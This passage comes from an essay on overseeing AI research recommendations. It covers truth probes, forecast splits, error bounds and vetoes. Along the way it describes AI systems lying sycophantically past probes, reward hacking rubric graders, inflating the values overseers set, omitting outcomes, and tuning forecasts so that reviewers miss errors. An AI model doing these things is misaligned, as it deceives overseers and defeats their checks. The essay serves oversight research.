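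Schopf and colleagues describe their probes as reading the model's latent beliefs about novelty, but the probes were trained on human ratings and may have learned to predict those ratings from whatever the activations contained about each idea. They also predicted the ratings poorly, scoring 20 to 25 on a 0-to-100 measure that weighs all five ratings equally. Random guessing would score up to about 20.

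McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, looked for signs of quality in the features of sparse autoencoders. They had Gemma 2 models summarize computer-science papers and used the features active in the summaries to predict whether a paper was in the top or bottom quarter for citations. The predictions were right 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% for an ordinary text classifier. Useful features included those for literature surveys and for the names of popular technologies such as cloud computing. These features help predict citations, but a funder who relied on them would favor surveys and fashionable topics.

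### Separating likelihood from desirability

An overseer can test whether a probe on forecasts has the same problem by varying an outcome's likelihood and desirability independently. Lotteries make this easy because their probabilities are known exactly. For example, the prompt might describe an official drawing one ball from 100, of which 80 are red, with a clinic gaining funding for vaccines if the ball is red. The overseer then applies the probe to the statement "The clinic will gain the funding." In other versions, only 20 balls are red, or the clinic will lose existing funding if the ball is red.

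A probe that mixed likelihood with approval might give these invented readings:

| Statement | Actual chance | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic will gain the funding | 80% | 85% |
| The clinic will lose the funding | 80% | 65% |
| The clinic will gain the funding | 20% | 45% |
| The clinic will lose the funding | 20% | 25% |

When the chance of an outcome rises from 20% to 80%, the probe's readings rise by 40 points, averaged over good and bad outcomes. A perfect probe's readings would rise by 60. The readings are also 20 points higher for good outcomes than for bad ones, averaged over the two chances, while a perfect probe would show no difference.

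Every statement also needs a negated version, such as "The clinic will not gain the funding." The readings for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. If they are 85% and 35%, the probe is biased toward "true." The overseer can correct for this bias by averaging 85% with 100% minus 35%, which gives 75%.

The same averaging doesn't remove approval, because negating a good outcome makes it a bad one. Suppose the actual chance of a good outcome is 80%, and approval adds 10 points to good outcomes and subtracts 10 from bad ones. The probe then gives the statement 90% and its negation 10%. These add up to 100%, and averaging the first number with 100% minus the second still gives 90%. A probe can therefore pass every test of negation while reading approval, and only a comparison between good and bad outcomes with equal chances will reveal this.

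Negation helps distinguish approval of an outcome from a reaction to pleasant words. "The clinic will not lose the funding" describes a good outcome with an unpleasant word. If the probe's reading is lower for this sentence than for an equally likely "The clinic will gain the funding", the probe is probably reacting to "lose". The overseer should also use natural opposites, such as "The clinic will keep the funding", so that the test doesn't depend on the word "not". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) varies its negations in this way, for example by changing a statement that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen to say nitrogen and carbon instead.

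Lotteries don't have to resolve, so the overseer can write as many as needed. If the gap between good and bad outcomes has a standard deviation of 15 points across topics, 100 matched pairs would measure the average gap with a standard error of 1.5 points.

A lottery differs a lot from a research forecast, so the next step is to use invented experiments. The overseer could tell the model that 12 of the last 40 training runs scored above 50, and ask for a reading on whether the next run will too. In one version the score counts correct answers, and in the other it counts dangerous ones. The evidence is the same in both versions, so the readings should be the same. The overseer can then pair real forecasts of good results with real forecasts of bad results that came true equally often.

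The model should also state a probability for every item, because the gap may come from the model's beliefs rather than from an error in the probe. People often overestimate the chance of what they want, and a model might do the same. If the stated probabilities are also 20 points higher for good outcomes, the probe may be correctly reading overoptimistic beliefs. If only the probe shows the gap, it is probably picking up the model's approval of the outcomes. If only the stated probabilities show it, the model may be distorting its reports, which is what the overseer wants to detect.

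Removing the approval axis from a biased probe's truth direction could discard much of what the probe is supposed to read, because the axis that Lu and colleagues found also carries assent to facts. Adding the matched lotteries to the training statements is a safer correction. The overseer can label each one by whether the ball turned out to be red, so that good and bad outcomes come true equally often and approval no longer helps the probe predict the label.

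The control can't be applied to the sentence "Debate is a promising alignment agenda" until someone rewrites it as forecasts. "Promising" combines likelihood and desirability, and no draw of balls would make the sentence true, so the overseer can't hold its likelihood fixed while changing its desirability.

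## When checked forecasts can stand in for the whole judgment

Suppose an AI system recommends agenda B over agenda A from the earlier example. With the near-term outcome worth 10 points and the long-term one worth 100, B leads by 17 to 11. The overseer can't check the recommendation as a whole, but has checked the four forecasts behind it, and a probe's readings match the probabilities that the system wrote down. The overseer could then fund B without forming any view of its promise, provided that five things are true:

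1. The forecasts cover everything that could change the decision.
2. The probe gives a valid reading of each forecast.
3. The system's errors have not gathered in the part of the judgment that nobody checks.
4. The overseer supplies the outcome values.
5. The system does not control which questions the overseer asks.

None of these has to hold perfectly, because a large lead can survive some error.

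### How large a lead is safe

Let e be the largest error in any of the probabilities. An error of e in the chance of an outcome worth v points moves an agenda's total by e × v, so errors in all the forecasts together can move it by at most e times the sum of the values. At worst, the leader's total is too high by that amount and the other agenda's is too low by the same amount. The remainder could also favor the agenda that is behind, by at most some amount D. If the two agendas share a list of outcomes and values, the ranking is safe when:

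gap > 2e × (sum of outcome values) + D

B leads by 6 points, and the values add up to 110. If e is 0.03, errors could change the lead by 2 × 0.03 × 110 = 6.6 points, so the ranking fails the test even without the remainder. Lowering both of B's probabilities by 0.03 and raising both of A's by 0.03 puts A ahead, 14.3 to 13.7. If e is 0.02, errors could change the lead by 4.4 points, which leaves only 1.6 for the remainder. One unlisted outcome worth 10 points would account for all 1.6 if A were 16 percentage points more likely than B to achieve it.

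The error e can come both from the probe misreading the system's credence and from the credence itself being wrong. If the probe is accurate to within 0.01 and the credence to within 0.02, e is 0.03 and B fails.

Good calibration doesn't put a limit on e either. Suppose half of the long-term outcomes being forecast have a 5% chance of happening and the other half have a 25% chance. A forecaster who gives 15% to every outcome is perfectly calibrated but wrong by ten percentage points each time. An overseer can roughly estimate e by giving some of the questions to people with more time and information and seeing how far their answers differ from the original forecasts, but the estimate will always involve some judgment.

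### Rare and valuable outcomes

The long-term outcome accounts for 4.0 of the 4.4 points of possible error, and the near-term outcome accounts for 0.4. If the long-term forecasts were accurate to within 0.01, the overseer could tolerate an error of 0.10 in the near-term ones, because the total possible error would then be 2 × (10 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.01) = 4 points.

The forecasts that need the most accuracy are the hardest to test. Each outcome below has an expected value of 5 points. The last column applies the earlier calibration formula to give the number of resolved cases needed to measure that value with a standard error of one point.

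| Value of outcome | Chance | Standard error needed | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 25 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.01 | 475 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.001 | 4,975 |

Forecasting tournaments offer little help with the lower rows. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) respond to Nassim Taleb and others, who had dismissed such tournaments as useless for predicting extreme events. They explain that the tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, used events that the question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance. They concede that sound statistical reasons exist to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before it disappears. But they argue that people who refuse to estimate the chance of rare disasters still rely on unstated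 estimates when they decide which ones to guard against.

The Brier score also gives little weight to mistakes about rare events. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected score, about 120 times less than saying 40% when the true chance is 50%. But if the rare outcome is worth 1,000 points and the common outcome 10, the first mistake distorts the total by 9 points and the second by 1. Tetlock and colleagues mention an alternative, the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score, the first mistake adds about 70% as much to the expected penalty as the second. An overseer who cares about rare outcomes should use it, though it still needs resolved cases.

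### Outcomes that are hard to resolve

An overseer who insists on checkable forecasts will be tempted to drop the others, including many of the most important. If the overseer drops the forecast of the long-term outcome because nobody can resolve it before 2040, agenda A leads 6 to 2. The outcome still matters, but it is now part of the remainder, where it favors B by 10 points.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that wrote 14,073 forecasting questions and kept 1,499 of them. It kept a question only if an AI checker was very certain that another AI could resolve it, and other checkers removed questions that were ambiguous or poor tests of skill. Clear and timely resolution was one of the team's primary aims, and relevance to decisions was a secondary one. These priorities are sensible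 for comparing forecasters, which was the team's purpose, but they are a bad way to choose questions about what to fund. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise note that their research tasks are easy to verify and don't test the choice of problem, which is most of what a judgment of promise is about.

Zhong and colleagues warn against treating a field's later choices as a standard of merit, which is a reason not to judge an agenda by how many researchers take it up.

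Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend combining questions that are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. Interviews can help make the first kind more relevant. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of that chance. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. About 20% of the interview questions concerned alignment, compared with 12% on the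 platforms.

These figures describe how much eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions resolve. Even the best question was weak evidence, providing only about 6% of the information that knowing the final answer would. Choosing better questions therefore reduces the remainder but doesn't remove it.

The overseer can look for gaps in coverage by comparing what turned out to matter in finished projects with the original list. If most of the value came from unlisted outcomes, as it did for IceCube's supernova detector, checking the forecasts tested only a small part of the judgment.

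### Recommendations that please the overseer

Truth probes trained on ordinary true and false statements are poor at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. This weakness is especially awkward for checking recommendations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked them again with a note from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. The probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but their AUC on the sycophantic lies was about 0.55, hardly better than chance.

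A system that recommends debate because the overseer likes debate is in a similar position. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make the problem worse, since the probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original model but 0.62 in the chat-trained version. The overlap Lu and colleagues found between approval and assent is another reason for caution.

The best answer is to include flattering lies in the probe's training data. Probes trained on all kinds of statements together did well on each kind, so the model represented the difference and the narrower probes had missed it. This approach works only for kinds of distortion the overseer has thought of. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure, in which probes for a model's confidence did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

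A simple test is to tell the system in one conversation that the overseer hopes debate will succeed and in another that the overseer doubts it will. If the stated forecast changes but the probe's reading doesn't, the probe is working as intended. If both change, the overseer shouldn't rely on the reading, because either the probe is responding to the overseer's hopes or the system's credence is that easy to influence.

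### Errors in the part nobody checks

Checking part of a judgment can make the rest worse if developers also train the system to pass the checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain, and had another model grade each answer against its rubric. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model.

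Weak graders made many mistakes, but the more troubling result came from a strong grader that applied the medical rubrics well. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding a fault, so the model probably learned to include more. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports a similar pattern within rubrics, where the total score rises while particular qualities decline.

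A forecast is harder to game than a checklist, because a model can add a missing item to its answer but can't make judges ten points more accurate by saying it will. This protection is strongest when the overseer scores forecasts against results, and weaker when the only check is a probe or a reviewer's opinion. It doesn't cover anything the forecasts leave out. For example, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts about debate isn't rewarded for mentioning that the project would take the field's best researchers away from more urgent work.

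The comparison that exposed the problem would work for research too. Some experts could rate whole recommendations without seeing the forecasts. If the totals from the split keep rising as training continues while those ratings fall, errors are probably building up in the remainder. Mahmoud and colleagues used only AI models as judges, so overseers would want people to do at least some of the rating.

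### Research tasks that are hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, give broader reasons to expect errors that nobody notices. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of alignment research. The plan's main product is an estimate of the chance that the next AI system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, because they are concerned with research that looks convincing but is wrong even without any intent to sabotage it.

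Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success. Others are "fuzzy", though people can still do some of them well, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge, such as choosing research directions. Training agents on human approval doesn't correct these errors and tends to leave the ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

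Later experiments usually expose mistakes in physics, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

A split breaks a hard task into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with this approach, which is one of the remedies they discuss. One is that some of the smaller tasks will still be fuzzy. Whether debate raises judges' accuracy by ten points is a fairly clear question, but how much we can infer from that result about supervising far more capable systems is not. The split moves the question about more capable systems into a later milestone or an outcome value without making it easier.

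The other difficulty is combining the answers. Suppose the chance that a system is scheming starts at 50%, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and would be worthless as evidence if it were. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would make the combined estimate too low by a factor of about fifty, even if the uncertainty reported in each paper were correct.

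Still, Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a task is worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They call it an open question how often this is true in alignment. Some evidence from ordinary forecasting is encouraging. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster consider three to five smaller questions before answering each of 500 main ones, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The smaller questions also came with extra research, which may explain the gain.

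Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, a large part of the field, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That seems right for a single experiment on debate, but choosing between debate and a rival approach for the next ten years looks more like the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

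One suggestion is to test remedies on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't. To test the split, an overseer could give non-experts either an AI system's plain recommendation or the same recommendation rewritten as forecasts and values, with errors planted in some of each. If the rewritten version doesn't help them find the errors, there is little reason to trust it with questions that experts can't judge either.

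### Errors shared across forecasts

The decision rule cautiously assumes that every error hurts the leading agenda, because forecasts from one system are unlikely to have independent errors. If the four errors were independent and 0.03 were instead their standard deviation, B's lead of 6 points would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, and B would be ahead about 92% of the time.

Some shared errors are harmless. If every probability is 0.03 too high, both totals rise by 3.3 points and B still leads by 6. Shared errors do damage when they affect one agenda more than the other. A system that overrates anything mathematical might be too optimistic about both of B's outcomes and neither of A's. If it overestimated each of B's probabilities by 0.03, B's true lead would be 2.7 points instead of 6.

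Asking several systems helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors are independent. The correlation probably overstates how similar the models' judgment is, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. When an unlikely event happens, all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, even if each model estimated the probability well.

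Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average. So did the five newer combinations of models that Bosse and colleagues tested, whose average forecasts were between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models are more likely than others to choose the same wrong answers, even when different companies built them. Independent second opinions may therefore become harder to find as models improve.

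Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, an attractive way to check forecasts that won't resolve for decades. Two separate teams of proven forecasters each predict the other team's median answer. The teams get a score within days, and in theory their best strategy is to give their honest estimate. But if both teams overrate mathematical agendas, they will still predict each other's answers accurately and earn excellent scores. At least one team should be people, preferably ones who haven't consulted the AI system.

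### Values hidden inside forecasts

Having forecasters supply probabilities and decision makers supply values, as Tetlock and colleagues recommend, works only if the forecasts contain no value judgments. Suppose an AI system gives debate a 60% chance of "substantial progress" within three years and a rival 30%. The overseer values substantial progress at 30 points, so debate leads by 18 to 9. But the system counted any gain of at least five percentage points in judges' accuracy as substantial, and the overseer would have required fifteen. Debate has only a 20% chance of meeting that standard and the rival still has 30%, so the rival leads by 9 to 6. The probe could read the 60% correctly without revealing that the system and the overseer meant different things by "substantial."

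In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for factual claims like these, in which at least one term, such as "well-being" or "health", depends on a view of what is good. Alexandrova argues that science should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them. That seems right for research promise too, since a forecast with every value removed might be about something nobody cares about. The overseer can keep "substantial progress" in the forecast as long as the overseer, not the system, decides what it means.

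Before anyone makes a forecast, two people can test the question's wording by trying to resolve it with a few invented results. If they agree that accuracy rose by seven points but disagree about whether that is "substantial", the question still contains a value judgment that someone has to settle.

The overseer also needs information to set the values, and may get it from the same system. By vividly describing what a working safeguard would prevent, the system could raise the value the overseer gives the safeguard from 30 to 100 and change the ranking of A and B. It is safer for the overseer to set the values before the system makes its recommendation, or at least before learning which agenda each outcome favors.

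### Who chooses the questions

Even a list of accurate forecasts with fair definitions can mislead if it omits relevant outcomes. Suppose agendas A and B are equally good. There are ten relevant outcomes, each worth 10 points, and B is 20 percentage points more likely than A to achieve five of them and 20 percentage points less likely to achieve the other five. A system that lists only the first five gives B a lead of 5 × 10 × 0.20 = 10 points. Every listed forecast is accurate, so no probe or later result will reveal the bias. The omission may not be deliberate, because a system that already favors B may generate B's strengths first.

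Someone other than the system could write the list as a precaution, but people who know less about the agendas than the system does will want its help. The same problem arises whenever someone uses an AI to reduce a large body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues note that having an agent pick out a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine but requires trust in the agent's choice.

The open list suggested earlier is a workable compromise, as long as supporters of the rival agenda can add to it and nobody can remove anything. If checking every forecast takes too much work, the overseer can check a random sample, drawn after the system has committed to its forecasts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, keeping the rubric fixed but randomly choosing which criteria count toward the reward. If a system has distorted 8 of 40 forecasts, a random sample of 10 has a 92%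 chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can't reveal outcomes missing from the list, so the overseer should sometimes ask a second group to write a list from scratch. If the two lists rank the agendas differently, the ranking depends on who wrote the list.

### Replacing, vetoing and directing attention

An overseer who doubts some of the five premises can still use the split, but for something less ambitious than replacing the whole judgment.

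**Replacing the judgment** means funding whichever agenda has the higher total, and it depends on all five premises. It is most plausible for short experiments with an agreed measure of success, like the choice between computer programs in the study by Foster and colleagues. Forecasts about these experiments resolve quickly, there is little disagreement about values, and a mistake wastes only a few hours. It can also work when one agenda is ahead on every outcome. Long-term choices between alignment agendas rarely meet either condition.

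**Vetoing** means rejecting a recommendation, or sending it back, when a forecast it depends on fails a check. The recommendation of B depends on its long-term forecast. A's near-term advantage is worth 4 points and its long-term chance is 5%, so B needs a long-term chance of more than 9% to stay ahead. If independent forecasters put B's chance at 7%, the case for B fails, even if the system rates B highly on everything else. When a recommendation depends on many forecasts, a weighted total can hide the failure of one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics, where an answer that misses a critical requirement can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

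Forecasts can justify a veto even if they don't cover everything, because lacking one essential is enough to reject a recommendation. But passing is weak evidence that a recommendation is good, since it may lack an essential that the forecasts don't cover. The overseer should also use few checks. If each check independently rejects 5% of good recommendations, two will block about 10% of them and ten will block 40%. The system must not be able to keep submitting recommendations until one passes. If each bad recommendation has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. The overseer should veto only on forecasts about what the work will achieve. A veto based on whether the central theory was probably true would have stopped the research on bacteria and ulcers.

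**Directing attention** means using the forecasts to decide what people should examine. For alignment agendas, the evidence supports this use best. Under the decision rule, if e is 0.03, B's lead isn't safe even with no remainder, so reviewers should work on the long-term forecasts. If e is 0.02, they can turn to the remainder and ask whether anything missing from the list could favor A by 1.6 points or more. That question is narrower than asking which agenda is more promising, and people may answer it more reliably. They have plenty of room to improve, since researchers in TASTE agreed on ordinary pairs of proposals only 53% of the time.

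This use takes the most human time, and it can fail if reviewers look only at recommendations with a large remainder. A system can eliminate the remainder by adjusting its forecasts until they reproduce its verdict. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random selection of the recommendations whose forecasts and values seem to explain everything.
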